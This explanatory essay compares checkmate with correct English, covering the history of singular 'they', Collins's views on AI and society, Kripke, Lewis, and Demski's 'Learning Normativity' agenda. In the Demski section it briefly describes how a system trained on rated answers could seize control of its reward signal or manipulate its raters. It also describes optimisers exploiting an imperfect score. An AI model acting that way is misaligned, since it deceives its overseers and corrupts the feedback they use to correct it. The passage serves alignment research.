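# AI and goals that society redefines, such as linguistic correctness

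## What it means for a goal's standard to change

A goal's standard is whatever decides whether an attempt at the goal counts as a success. A player who wants to checkmate an opponent can check the board against the rules of chess. A person who wants to speak correct English has no exact equivalent to check, because whether a sentence is correct depends on how members of a language community actually speak and write and on what they accept from one another, both of which change.

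Checkmate is a formally specified goal because its standard is a written rule that a procedure can check without asking anyone. Correct English is a socially set goal, whose standard is the practice and judgment of a community at a given time. The difference matters for artificial intelligence because language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn English from text that people wrote before some date, and the community keeps changing its English after that date.

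### Checkmate

Under Article 1.4 of the *Laws of Chess* by FIDE (2022), the world governing body of chess, each player's object is to attack the opponent's king so that the opponent has no legal move. A player who does this has given checkmate and won, and under Article 5.1.1 the game ends immediately, provided the last move was legal. Article 3 defines how each piece moves and attacks and what makes a move legal.

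These articles give a procedure for identifying checkmate. The first step is to see whether an enemy piece attacks the king. If one does, the next is to list every move open to the player in check. If the king would still be under attack after every one of them, the position is checkmate. A short computer program can do this, and any two people who do it carefully will agree on the result.

Some questions in chess do require judgment. According to their preface, the Laws of Chess cannot cover every situation, so arbiters must judge the rest. For example, a player who touches a piece on purpose must move it, but a player who brushes it by accident need not, so someone has to decide whether the touch was deliberate. Determining whether a position is checkmate requires no such judgment.

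The Laws also change. FIDE (2023) announced that its General Assembly had approved a new version, which came into force on 1 January 2023. The main change reduced a penalty in rapid games from two minutes to one. The revision had an identifiable author, text and date. Later that year, FIDE (2023) reported that a sub-committee had found the Laws "structurally obsolete", with a core almost fifty years old that had been patched piece by piece since. Even so, an arbiter can always consult the text in force.

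The 2023 revision also changed the pronouns used for players. In *Traduttore, traditore..!*, Escafre, who chairs FIDE's Rules Commission, reports that the old Laws used "he", "him" or "his" 179 times and "she" or "her" twice, with a sentence explaining that the masculine words included the feminine ones. In the new Laws the counts are 178 and 177, and the extra masculine pronoun refers to a chess king. The pieces moved as before, but FIDE no longer accepted the English in which the old text described the players. It chose "he/she", at a time when many English writers would have used "they".

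### Singular "they"

Much of the public argument over whether "they" may refer to one person conflates two uses. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, distinguishes them from each other and from the ordinary plural. Generic singular "they" goes with a singular expression that picks out nobody in particular, as in "any expert worth their salt". Specific singular "they" refers to a definite individual whose gender is unknown to the speaker or hearer, or who is non-binary (neither a man nor a woman), as in Hartmann's example "Judith Butler defended their stance".

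English borrowed plural "they" from Scandinavian settlers, and by the fourteenth century writers were also using it generically, for a single unspecified person. The exact year this began is uncertain. Linguist Dennis Baron's blog, The Web of Language, dates the first appearance to 1365, while Mental Floss' *The 600-Year History of the Singular 'They'* follows another of Baron's posts in giving 1375, the date of the poem *William and the Werewolf*. Hardly anyone objected to the usage for about four centuries after that.

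In the middle of the eighteenth century, Ann Fisher's *A New Grammar* recommended "he" for a person of either sex, the earliest such advice from a grammarian that historians know of. By the 1790s American newspapers were complaining about singular "they". The Web of Language describes an exchange of 1794 in which three women, criticised in print for using the pronoun, replied that they had wished to conceal the person's gender and invited their critic to invent a better word. Nineteenth-century critics called the usage "illiterate", arguing that a pronoun must agree in number with the word it stands for. By the 1850s newspaper columnists had noticed that a pronoun is also supposed to agree in gender, which "he" does not do when it refers to a woman. Some people proposed new pronouns instead. "Thon" (1884) and "heer" (1912) got into respected dictionaries, but almost nobody used them.

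The ban also had little effect on everyday speech. In a 1998 study of the British National Corpus, Jürgen Gerner found that British speakers of every class, age and region used "they" more often than "he" or any other option after words like "everybody". The ban did hold in edited prose, where authorities eventually relaxed it, though not steadily. The *Chicago Manual of Style*, which many American book publishers follow, approved singular "they" in 1993, was criticized, and had withdrawn its approval by its 2010 edition.

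The Associated Press (AP), whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, changed its rule on singular "they" in March 2017. Berendzen (2017), in *AP style for first time allows use of they as singular pronoun*, compares the old and new entries. The old entry marked "Everyone raised their hands" as wrong. The new one allowed "they" for one person "in limited cases" where the alternative would be too awkward, though AP still preferred that writers reword the sentence. Paula Froke, the stylebook's lead editor, gave two reasons for the change: people already spoke this way, and some people do not identify as "he" or "she". She admitted that she sometimes wrote singular "they" naturally and then had to change it.

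Chicago relaxed its own rule at about the same time. The Columbia Journalism Review pointed out that neither manual had approved "everyone has their own views" without qualification, though many readers thought they had. Two years later the American Psychological Association (APA), whose manual governs writing in much of social science, went further and endorsed "they" in its 2019 edition, both for a person of unknown gender and for a named person who uses it as their pronoun.

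In September 2019 the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster added the non-binary sense of "they". *How I learned to stop worrying and love the singular ‘they’* (Freethought Blogs, 2020) quotes the publisher's explanation that the sense had become common in edited text, on social media and in conversation, so its use was beyond doubt "established in the English language".

With the generic singular "they", mostly the authorities' verdict changed, since ordinary speakers had never stopped using it. Using "they" for a named non-binary person is a change in usage itself, and it happened within a few decades at most. AP treated the two uses differently even in 2017. *Making a case for a singular 'they'* (Easton, 2017) gives separate advice for stories about people who ask not to be called "he" or "she". It tells writers to use the person's name or reword the sentence, and to explain "they" to the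 reader if it is essential.

The six-century history that defenders of the newer use often cite is that of the generic use. The history of "you" is a better argument. "You" was once a plural and replaced "thou" for one person, yet, as Merriam-Webster remarked in a note relayed by ArtsJournal (2019), "we don’t complain that singular ‘you’ is ungrammatical". This precedent doesn't prove that the newer "they" is correct today, but it does show that English speakers can turn a plural pronoun into a singular one and later forget that anyone minded.

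Drift is a change in the standard itself, not merely in the cases people apply it to. A new chess position does not involve drift, because it is a new case under an old standard. But the standard for linguistic correctness has changed for sentences such as "This is my friend Jay, I met them at work", so the same community can judge the same words differently a generation later.

### Who decides what is correct

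Linguists distinguish descriptive accounts of grammar, which describe how speakers use the language, from prescriptive accounts, which set rules for how they should use it. In Language on the Move's *Is it ok for linguists to hate new words?* (2024), the linguist Dave Sayers gives the usual professional view that a dictionary is a record of usage, not a rule book. When speakers largely gave up "shall" for "will", the editors of the Cambridge dictionary marked "shall" as old-fashioned.

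Records have their own delays, though, and competent editors watching the same language can write different entries. After a 2019 petition about the definition of "woman", Cambridge's editors added a sense that covers transgender women, while the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s editors added only a new example sentence.

Descriptivists can still call some usage wrong, as the philosophers Barber and Stainton argue in *Linguistic Prescriptivism*. Linguists correct their students' essays and foreign learners' mistakes like everyone else, and no camp defends "He sleep is quiet no". Linguists object to corrections based on rules that speakers never followed, such as the ban on ending a sentence with a preposition. John Dryden decided in the seventeenth century that this construction was an error, though he used it himself, and he may have been reasoning from Latin.

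Barber and Stainton also consider a comparison with chess. Moving a rook diagonally is wrong because it breaks a rule of the game, and people who object to split infinitives may believe that they are upholding a rule of English in just the same sense. The trouble is finding the rule. In chess one can point to Article 3. In English one can point to a grammar book, but then somebody has to show that the book has the language right, and the evidence for that is usage again. (Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, makes a usage correct beyond the fact that a community accepts it.)

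Style guides fall between the two. AP's stylebook is a written rule for AP's own staff, and until 2017 a copy editor there could check "Everyone raised their hands" against the entry almost as an arbiter checks a position. The sentence was wrong by AP style, which is a much narrower fault than being wrong in English. AP's editors claimed no more than that, and Berendzen reports them saying that other newsrooms might have to make their own decisions about the language of gender. The 2017 change made the rule harder to check, because an editor now has to judge whether the alternative is "overly awkward or clumsy".

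Some languages have an academy with official standing, which English lacks. The Académie française promotes French words in place of English borrowings, such as "ordinateur" for "computer". Barber and Stainton note that it has eliminated some borrowings, but that the standard term in Europe is still "le week-end", while French speakers in North America say "la fin de semaine". An academy can announce a rule on a given day, much as FIDE does, but the announcement changes what counts as correct French only if French speakers adopt it.

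Groups within a language community hold different standards at any one time, and they may not take up a change evenly. Teenagers led the spread of "like" to introduce a loose quotation ("He was like, I don't care!"), and many schoolteachers banned it from their classrooms. Language on the Move defends this use because it lets a speaker report the gist of a remark without vouching for the exact words. British writers must distinguish the noun "practice" from the verb "practise", but American writers don't have to. Children who speak African American English, which has its own grammar, have to adapt to a "standard" dialect that other children learn at home. Whether a usage is correct therefore depends on who is using it, on what occasion and when.

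### How a language model gets its English

In machine learning, engineers choose an objective, a numerical score of how well a program is doing, instead of writing out the program's behaviour step by step. A training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers to improve the score. For chess, the objective can come from the Laws of Chess, which give one point for a win, half a point for a draw and nothing for a loss. Nobody knows how to write a formula like that for correct English, so the developers of language models use text prediction as a substitute.

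A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text (strictly, to each token, which is a word or a piece of one). It is trained on an enormous collection of human writing. At each point in the text, it incurs a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word the writer used and ln is the natural logarithm. For example, if the text is "Everyone raised their hands" and the model is given the first two words, the penalty is about 0.69 if it gave "their" a probability of 0.5, and about 2.3 if it gave 0.1.

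Over many such cases, a model gets the lowest average penalty when its probabilities match how often the writers used each word. If 70 per cent of them wrote "their" in a given context, the best probability to give "their" is 0.7. The penalty is formally specified, and a computer can calculate it without asking anyone, but it rewards matching the usage in the collection. That collection mixes decades and registers, and some of it is newspaper prose that editors corrected under AP's old rule.

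This stage produces a base model, which is trained only to predict text. It has a training cutoff, the date after which no text entered its training data. The training data for a model with a 2016 cutoff would include AP's ban but no news of its repeal. Developers can train a newer model or supply recent documents with a user's request, but the base model's parameters do not change when the community changes its standard.

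Most developers then add feedback training, which trains the model further on human judgments of its answers. In the common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers to the same request. Since people are slow and expensive, developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts human judgments as a score. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. A rater who learned at school that "everyone" takes "his" may prefer a different answer from one who did not, so the scores can depend on which raters the developer hired and the year they did the work.

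Comparing checkmate with singular "they" raises three questions. The first is whether these are different kinds of goal, since FIDE also amends its Laws and AP's stylebook is also a written text. The second is whether a machine can learn a standard set by people's practice, and keep up as it changes, when people disagree and usually nobody announces the change. The third concerns alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to what people intend and value. Norms of politeness, privacy and fairness also depend on communities that revise them. A system that kept the norms of its training cutoff would eventually enforce outdated ones, like the old ban on singular "they", while a system that adopted every new practice immediately could end up following any norm at all.

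## Whether formal and socially set goals differ in kind

FIDE amends the Laws of Chess and the AP publishes its rules in a stylebook, so checkmate and correct English may differ only in how often the standard changes and how completely it is written down. The sociologist Harry Collins thinks they differ more fundamentally. He spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and learned to discuss their subject well enough to pass for one of them in blind tests, though he never did their physics. He concluded that knowledge, and above all language, belongs to groups, and that individuals draw it from the groups they live in.

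### Collins's case for a difference in kind

Collins (2021), in *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics*, points out that chess and the board game Go have a fixed format, fixed rules and a fixed end-point. DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached world-champion strength at both within days by playing against itself, but Collins did not think this brought it much closer to speaking a language. A person who sat down to a game in April 2020 would first have made small talk about the coronavirus crisis, which AlphaZero could not do and would not have learned by playing more chess.

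What a speaker should say depends on the people around them. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, compares a speaker to a thermometer. The society around a person determines what they can speak fluently, just as the liquid around a thermometer determines its reading. He thinks AI researchers who concentrate on the brain have been studying the thermometer rather than the liquid.

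An older distinction of Collins's bears on why a machine might manage chess but not conversation. Collins and Thorne (2026) illustrate it in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* with a salute and a greeting. A soldier who repeats the movement of a salute has saluted again, and moving a rook is similar in this respect. Someone who repeats a greeting in a different social situation may come across as joking, hostile or mad, so a competent speaker has to vary the behaviour to perform the same action. Collins calls the salute "mimeomorphic" and the greeting "polimorphic".

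Collins sorts machines into six levels by how far they share in human society:

- Level I is engineered intelligence, such as the controller of a washing machine.
- Level II machines do a job that a person once did, but people have to repair their output, usually without noticing. A calculator converts a height of 69 inches to 175.26 centimetres, and the user reads this as 175, because nobody's height is stable to a tenth of a millimetre.
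- Level III machines can repair people's broken or incomplete speech as well as people repair theirs, which requires a grasp of social context.
- Level IV machines do the same by broadly the same mechanism as humans.
- Level V machines form groups that develop human-like cultures of their own.
- Level VI machines form an alien society.

In 2021 Collins placed AI at the top of Level II and called the step to Level III huge. His test for Level III is a demanding version of the Turing Test, in which a judge converses by text with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. He gave the sentence "The trophy would not fit the suitcase because it was too small" as one example of what machines still got wrong. A translator into French has to know that "it" is the suitcase to choose the right gender.

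He had already turned the argument into a prediction in his 2018 book *Artifictional Intelligence*. The prediction, as reproduced in Conversational Leadership's *Against Humanity's Surrender to Computers*, is that no computer will be fluent in a natural language unless it is "fully embedded in normal human society", and that incremental progress on current techniques will not embed a computer in society in this way.

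### What happened to the prediction

Language models became fluent anyway, without a childhood, a body or a place in a community. They learned from a great deal of text and some human ratings. In 2021 Collins already reported that programs solved about 90 per cent of puzzles like the trophy sentence, though he attributed this to ad hoc engineering because people solve nearly all of them.

By 2024 Collins had given up part of the claim. He wrote that learning from the statistics of text "works brilliantly when it comes to writing fluent English", because nearly everyone who contributed to the text writes fluently. He also accepted that such a system could in principle keep up with a changing society, as far as the internet reflects the changes. Programmers of earlier AI wrote the rules by hand, so their programs were out of date as soon as usage changed. He was puzzled that developers gave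 away the advantage of keeping up by imposing a training cutoff.

His revised claim is that models lack primary socialisation, the stage in which a family teaches a small child to speak. He speculates that children acquire the idea of truth at this stage, by hearing people always call the same object by the same name. A language model instead learns first from the whole internet, where fringe opinions look much like any others, and its developers try to make up for the missing socialisation afterwards through feedback training. *More Problems of Large Language Models in Comparison with Human Knowledge* (2026), which Collins wrote with Simon Thorne, Rob Evans and Paul Newbury, classifies 13 kinds of model failure and traces them mainly to where models get their information. One of these, according to Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language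 models* (2026), is a "response imperative", a tendency to answer with or without a reliable basis.

Collins and Thorne now say that neural networks are much closer to being embedded in society than earlier AI was, but that the embedding "is not complete". Speech is most of what is missing, because scientists work out new ideas by talking in small groups whose members trust one another, and only later write them down. When Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a competently written paper from the fringe of their field, they declined to pursue it for reasons not found in any textbook, such as never having heard of the journal.

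Collins and Thorne adapted the Monty Hall problem to show that models depend on what people have already written. In the original problem, a contestant picks one of three boxes, one holding a car and two holding goats. The host then opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a switch. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3. In the adapted version, the contestants are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 language models they tried in late April 2025 recommended switching. Ten people who had just heard the standard solution all raised the possibility that a survivor would rather have the goat.

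This result is less clear than it looks. Collins and Thorne left out four of the 14 human replies, two of them because they gave no explanation, and nothing in the puzzle establishes which prize the contestant wants. They expect later models to mention the goat's value once people have discussed the puzzle online, and they explain an earlier improvement the same way. In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser found that ChatGPT advised switching even when the doors were made of glass, and later versions got this right. But ChatGPT also perfectly handled a variant Collins invented, in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes. Online discussion of the glass doors does not obviously account for that, and Collins and Thorne admit that how ChatGPT did it "remains a puzzle".

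Suppose they are right about speech. New usage also tends to start there, as the quotative "like" did among teenagers, so a language model trained on text would learn of it late and lag behind the community, perhaps permanently. But this lag is a matter of degree, and it gives no reason to think that a machine cannot meet the standard itself.

Baum (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, already doubted that fluency needs full embedding. About a decade earlier, he had asked specialists in general-purpose AI whether such a system would need a physical robot body, a virtual one, or only a text or voice connection. Most thought the minimal connection would probably suffice, and Baum suspected that they were right, which they were about fluency. But Baum and Collins were both too pessimistic in thinking that deep learning, the technique behind today's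 models, probably could not master language. Baum's review repeats an example from Collins's book in which Google Translate turned the cricketing phrase "I field at short leg" into French and back as "I plant with short leg".

Another objection draws on Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who popularized the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but cannot put into words. The objection is that Collins wrongly treats animals as mere mechanisms, and so separates language from the bodily intelligence that humans share with other animals, and that machines lack a living body with needs to balance, more than they lack a society. Even on this view, a system only has to accomplish the same goal to match a human ability, even if nobody can write down the instructions. If so, language models count as fluent however they acquired the ability, and whether their English is correct depends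 on whether it meets the standard, not on whether they have lived as people do.

### The case for a difference of degree

In *Rules of Grammar*, Pullum lists "The bishop moves diagonally" alongside rules of grammar, table etiquette and parliamentary procedure. All of them define what is correct within some system, and people can break them, unlike laws of physics. These rules don't settle what anyone ought to do. For example, an actor playing a foreigner may have good reason to speak incorrect English.

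Even arithmetic has something like dialects, as Pullum shows with the expression 4^3^2, where ^ means "to the power of". Microsoft Excel works from the left and gives (4^3)^2 = 64^2 = 4,096. Google works from the right and gives 4^(3^2) = 4^9 = 262,144. Both calculate correctly, but a user who wants 262,144 and types the expression into Excel without brackets has still made a mistake, because the correct notation depends on the software's convention.

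In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke draws a more radical argument from his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. Reiland, in *Linguistic Mistakes*, distinguishes two senses in which Kripke calls this answer correct. It is correct arithmetic because 125 is the sum, and correct language because "plus", as the speaker has always meant it, stands for the function that gives 125 for these numbers.

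Kripke imagines a sceptic who doubts the claim about language. Perhaps the speaker has always used "plus" to mean a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise, x quus y = 5.

Every sum the speaker has done so far fits quus as well as plus. If the speaker meant quus, the answer that matches their past meaning is 5. The sceptic asks what fact about the speaker rules out quus.

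The speaker's past answers cannot determine which function the speaker meant, since they fit both. The way the speaker learned to add, by counting two heaps together, doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. The speaker's disposition to say "125" when asked doesn't help either. People are also disposed to make mistakes, so a disposition shows only what someone would say, not what they should say. Pullum applies the same challenge to grammar. Whatever is stored in a speaker's brain is just a fact about the brain, and it is hard to see how it could make a sentence that nobody has yet uttered right or wrong.

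Kripke's "sceptical solution" explains rule-following by the practice of a community instead of a fact inside the individual. A community says a child has mastered "plus" when the child's answers agree with the community's often enough, and it corrects the child when they do not. On this view, a person considered entirely alone could not be said to follow or break the rule. Philosophers still dispute both the argument and whether Wittgenstein held it.

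The same doubt can be raised about chess. A sceptic could claim that bishops move like rooks after move 10,000, in a game longer than any yet played. Article 3 of the Laws seems to rule this out, but the sceptic can reinterpret its words too. If Kripke is right, what counts as checkmate depends on players' agreement in practice, just as the correctness of singular "they" depends on agreement among speakers.

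A program can check for checkmate without asking anyone, but this does not answer Kripke's sceptic. Kripke pointed out that a machine can break down, and that whether an output is a malfunction depends on which function its builders meant it to compute, which is what the sceptic questions. This seems fair as philosophy, but it applies equally to every rule, so it cannot show that chess and English are alike in other respects. Chess players agree so completely about how to apply their rules that a programmer can encode them once, and the program will then judge positions nobody has ever seen as the players would. Kripke himself denied that the sum of two numbers is by definition whatever most people would answer, whereas correct English is much closer to being simply what people accept.

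José Antonio Pérez-Escobar and Deniz Sarikaya apply Wittgenstein's discussion to AI in *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that whatever keeps people following a rule in the same way should guide developers when they assemble training data and when they write fixed restrictions into a model. Kripke's problem also arises for written restrictions, since someone still has to apply their words to new cases.

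The rules of checkmate have also changed. Until the late fifteenth century, the piece that became the queen moved one square diagonally. European players then gave it its present range, so some positions that are checkmate today would not have been check before. Some of English, meanwhile, is settled. Almost everyone agrees that "recieve" is a misspelling, and a program can catch it with a word list. Collins and Thorne describe the same range in science, from settled to unsettled. They say that molecular biologists agree so completely on procedures that machines of the sort that win at fixed games could contribute, while at the frontier of physics much depends on judgment.

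### Correctness relative to a population and a time

The philosopher David Lewis showed how a standard could be exact even though nobody laid it down. In *Convention* (1969) he defined a convention as a regularity in how a population behaves in some recurring situation. Almost everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as the others do. They would also have preferred to follow some alternative if the others had followed that instead, and all of this is common knowledge among them. Driving on the left in Britain is a simple case, because the only reason to do it is that the others do.

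In "Languages and Language" (1975), Lewis applied this to speech. He treated a language as a mathematical function that assigns meanings to strings of sounds or marks. A population uses a language when its members have a convention of being truthful in it and trusting others to be. He allowed that a real population probably uses a cluster of very similar languages. Which function a population uses is a social fact, though the function itself is as formal as anything in chess.

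On this account, the English of 1800 and the English of 2026 are two different functions, so strictly speaking no language changes. Drift is the population's move from one language to another. "This is my friend Jay, I met them at work", said of one person, belongs to the language some English speakers use now, but probably not to any language used in 1800. Correctness therefore has a definite meaning, but only relative to a population and a time.

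One can deny that the goals differ in kind by treating the community and the time as inputs to the verdict. For chess, f(x) is 1 if position x is checkmate and 0 otherwise. For English, f(x, c, t) is 1 if community c counts utterance x as correct at time t and 0 otherwise. "Speak as the community counts correct at time t" is then a single goal that never changes, though the utterances that meet it do. Chess also needs an extra input, for the edition of the rules in force.

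Collins's thermometer fits this proposal rather well. The goal "show the temperature of the liquid" stays fixed even as the correct reading rises and falls. The proposal also removes an apparent puzzle about machines, since a system that aims at correct English can keep that goal when usage changes and need only update its belief about what the goal requires.

But a definition can pick out a quantity without providing a way to work it out. "The number of people now in London" has a definite answer, but finding it requires counting them. Someone with the rules of chess and unlimited computing power can determine the verdict on every possible position, but the same computer and the definition of f(x, c, t) won't tell them whether "them" may refer to Jay, because that depends on what members of c say and accept. They can estimate f for a given date from text written up to then, but they need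 new evidence from the community to learn whether it has changed since.

A perfect simulation of every English speaker might produce the verdict, but building it would require a complete description of the community at time t, which is the evidence that the definition leaves out.

The choice of c is also left open. Pullum's example is "I don't want no onions", which is incorrect in Standard English but is the ordinary way to refuse onions in the dialects of perhaps half a billion people. Reiland discusses a speaker who believes that "arcane" means "ancient". Some philosophers deny that this person makes a linguistic mistake, since one could say that they are correctly speaking a slightly different language. Reiland replies that someone who intends to speak English is answerable to what the word means in English. That seems right, but it relies on the speaker's intention. The developer of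 a language model has to decide whose English it should speak, and f does not determine that choice.

Even with c and t fixed, asking people does not always reveal the verdict. Pullum gives a sentence that calls Watergate a disaster "from which" Nixon's second term was destined "never to recover from". A reader may understand the sentence without noticing the doubled "from", but it is still incorrect. People's first reactions are therefore only evidence about f. The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski goes further and treats no judgment about correct usage as final.

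### Why self-play works for chess and not for English

AlphaZero could teach itself because its designers gave it the rules. It starts with a neural network whose moves are close to random. Two copies of the network play each other, and before each move the program uses the rules to look ahead at where the legal moves would lead. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program then adjusts the network to bring v, its earlier forecast of the result, closer to z, partly by reducing the penalty (z − v)². It also makes the moves that looking ahead had favoured more probable. After millions of games, the forecasts and the moves are very good, without any human having judged them.

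Two copies of a language model can converse just as tirelessly, but they cannot produce z. When the conversation ends, no rule determines whether its English was correct. Without people, the only verdict available is the models' own, which is an estimate of f based on the text and ratings they had already learned from. Training the models on that estimate may make them more consistent with each other, but it gives them no information about what English speakers now accept. They might settle into habits that no human speaker shares. By Lewis's definition, a group of machines with suitable expectations and preferences could have its own convention, and its members would be speaking their language correctly. That language would not be English, and Collins would have to consider whether the machines had reached Level V.

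Self-play can still help with parts of English that have written rules. Before 2017, a program could have penalised "Everyone raised their hands" under AP's rule and practised until it never wrote such a sentence. AP dropped the rule that year, so the program would have become very good at following a rule that no longer applied. A reward model can score any sentence, but its scores are estimates too.

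Collins was therefore wrong that a machine must live in society to be fluent, but right that it cannot work out correct English in isolation from society. The difference in kind is whether a goal's specification is enough to compute if the goal has been met. Who sets the standard and how often it changes seem more like differences of degree, and AP's house style falls between checkmate and English on both.

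| Property | Checkmate | AP style | Correct English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | FIDE, by publishing a text | AP's editors, by publishing a text | Members of a community, by what they say and accept |
| Whether a program can compute the verdict from the specification alone | Yes, for every position | Yes for a flat ban, but not where an editor must judge what is "overly awkward" | No, it also needs evidence from the community |
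| Whether the standard changes | Rarely, on a date that FIDE announces | From time to time, when AP revises an entry | Continually, and usually without an announcement |
| Whether the learner can affect the standard | Not by playing | Indirectly, if it influences the usage that AP's editors follow | Yes, if enough people read and copy what it writes |

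## Learning correctness when no judgment is final

Learners of correct English depend on evidence from the community, and almost every child learns the language even though that evidence contains errors. Children hear slips of the tongue and unfinished sentences. Their teachers know only some of the rules and teach a few that speakers never followed. Native speakers also misjudge sentences, as Pullum's doubled "from" shows.

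Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity* (2020), a research agenda for AI alignment, is about correct behaviour in general, roughly what people mean by "should". Its main example is linguistic correctness. Engineers usually train and test a program against a gold standard, a source of verdicts that they treat as true. Demski argues that correct English has no gold standard. What people commonly write, the rules they can state and their judgments of particular sentences are all good evidence of what is correct, but correct English can differ from all of them.

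A learner without a gold standard can still surpass its teachers. People recognise correct usage better than they produce it, so they can often repair a sentence just after saying it, and a learner with the same ability can supply its own corrections. Demski would call a language model superhuman if, among other things, its spelling and grammar were flawless. He didn't expect training that only rewards imitation to achieve this, because the model would learn people's errors too.

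### What the learner has to be able to do

Demski sets out nine requirements in three groups, which concern feedback, loss functions and reasoning. The starting point is that any piece of feedback may be wrong. Suppose a pupil thinks "Everyone raised their hands" has a 50% chance of being correct, and a teacher marks it wrong. If the pupil treated the mark as certain, no later evidence could change their mind.

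Demski considers two gentler rules. A Jeffrey update moves the pupil's probability to a chosen figure, such as 0.2, whatever the pupil believed before. Virtual evidence specifies only how strongly the mark counts, for example four to one against the sentence. The two rules agree for this pupil, who starts at even odds and moves to 1:4, or a probability of 0.2. They differ for a pupil who has read widely and is already 99 per cent sure that the sentence is correct. The Jeffrey update still moves that pupil to 0.2, while virtual evidence changes odds of 99:1 to 99:4, or about 0.96. Demski thinks virtual evidence is better, since the teacher only has to judge the strength of the mark.

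A learner has to work out what feedback means as well as how much weight to give it. A teacher who writes "weird" beside a phrase may mean that it is unusual or that it is bad, and the learner should keep both readings open. The learner may also discover that a whole type of feedback is unreliable. Demski suggests, for example, that his own might get worse right before lunch. If the pupil finds out that the teacher was applying AP style, which many newspapers use, the mark against "their" is still useful, but as evidence about that style. Demski also wants feedback to remain useful when the learner's concepts change. A pupil who learned the traditional parts of speech and later finds that they don't quite fit English should keep what those lessons taught about actual sentences.

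A loss function is the penalty that training reduces, such as −ln *p* for text prediction. Demski doubts that anyone can write a perfect one. The penalty for text prediction rewards matching usage, so a model that samples from its probabilities will type "recieve" as often as people do. A program could always choose the most probable spelling instead, but it would be wrong wherever most writers made the same mistake. A penalty based on raters' verdicts rewards copying their mistakes, and one based on a grammar book rewards following the book's false rules.

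An AI could learn the loss function, but it would need another loss function to guide that learning. For English, the lowest level is learning whether a sentence is correct. The next is learning how far to trust teachers, dictionaries and overheard speech, and the one above that is learning how to find out whom to trust. Each added level helps but leaves something new to specify. Demski wants the learner to be able to revise its views at every level, which is feasible only if lessons from one level carry over to others. For instance, Dryden condemned ending sentences with prepositions but did it himself. A learner could conclude that people don't always follow the rules they proclaim, and apply that lesson both to grammarians and to anyone who gives advice about which grammarians to trust.

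A learner can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. A pupil who thinks that "whom" is the polite form of "who" will correctly write "Whom did you see?", and a teacher who checks only answers will mark it correct. The pupil will later write "Whom is calling?" because of the same belief. Demski therefore wants people to be able to give feedback on all of an AI's reasoning. If a separate component processed the feedback and adjusted the rest of the system, nobody could correct that component's reasoning.

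This feedback also has to generalise to similar hypotheses, which is difficult. Suppose the pupil gives a probability of 0.4 to the hypothesis that "whom" is the polite form, 0.2 to the hypothesis that it is the educated form, and 0.4 to the hypothesis that it is the object form. The teacher rules out politeness. In the standard Bayesian treatment, the pupil deletes that hypothesis and scales up the other two to 0.33 and 0.67, so that they sum to 1. The "educated form" hypothesis has become more probable, although the teacher's objection applies to it just as well. Demski makes this point about Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible program, where deleting one bad program raises the probability of similar programs.

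Demski thinks feedback on answers alone cannot prevent two serious failures, in which a system takes control of its own reward signal or manipulates the people who judge it. Demski had found no citation for this claim but gave an argument for it. Applied to English, the argument is that the hypothesis "correct means whatever the rater marks as correct" will tend to predict the rater's marks better than the hypothesis "the rater is trying to report correct usage and sometimes fails". Feedback on answers therefore favours the wrong hypothesis, and a system that acts on that hypothesis would do as well by influencing the rater as by improving its English. A person who could inspect the system's reasoning could reject the hypothesis directly.

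### If English stopped changing

In another comment under *Learning Normativity*, a reader asked how much of the difficulty comes from language changing. The reader suggested that if French stopped changing, the Académie française would probably arrive at a pretty good set of rules. Demski admitted that he had not been thinking about change. His first reaction was that the difficulty would remain even if English stopped changing today. Counting how often people write something would still not show exactly what is correct, and people could still state only some of the rules, and would make mistakes.

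But he added that people who reflected on the rules of a frozen English would find things to correct, and that their corrections would change both usage and opinions about proper usage. They would probably also decide that a language ought to be adaptable. The old ban on singular "they" supports his claim that reflection changes usage, since critics arrived at the ban by reasoning about grammatical agreement and edited prose then followed it.

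So a learner of English must estimate today's f(x, c, t), the community's verdict on an utterance, from evidence that contains errors. Drift can also make evidence misleading even if it was accurate when given.

More judgments help correct errors that people make independently. If each of 11 raters judges a sentence correctly with probability 0.8, the majority verdict is right about 99 per cent of the time. Adding raters does not help if they all learned the same false rule at school, which is why Demski wants feedback that a learner can reinterpret. Nor does it help to collect more old judgments when usage drifts, because even 11,000 verdicts that were all correct in 2010 may be wrong today.

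The two uses of "they" illustrate the two problems fairly well. When AP allowed the generic use, it was mostly correcting an error about a standard that hadn't changed, whereas accepting "they" for a named person involved drift in the standard itself. A learner that saw only the stylebooks would see a reversed ruling in both cases.

### Quantilizers

Demski offered a trial solution, mainly to show that his requirements could be met. It starts from the problem that a program which optimises an imperfect score tends to find the options that the score most overrates, an effect called Goodhart's law. A quantilizer limits the damage by optimising only mildly. It needs a value function V that scores the options, a "safe" distribution S from which a random choice is unlikely to be disastrous, and a number p that sets how hard to optimise. It then chooses at random from the top p per cent of S, as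 ranked by V.

Suppose a program has to report that somebody forgot an umbrella, and S consists of ten sentences by human writers, all equally likely. V is a scorer trained on newspapers edited under AP's old rule. It ranks "Somebody left his or her umbrella" first, "Somebody left an umbrella" second, and "Somebody left their umbrella" well down the list. An ordinary optimiser would write the clumsy "his or her" sentence every time. With p = 20, the quantilizer picks one of the top two at random, so it writes that sentence only half the time.

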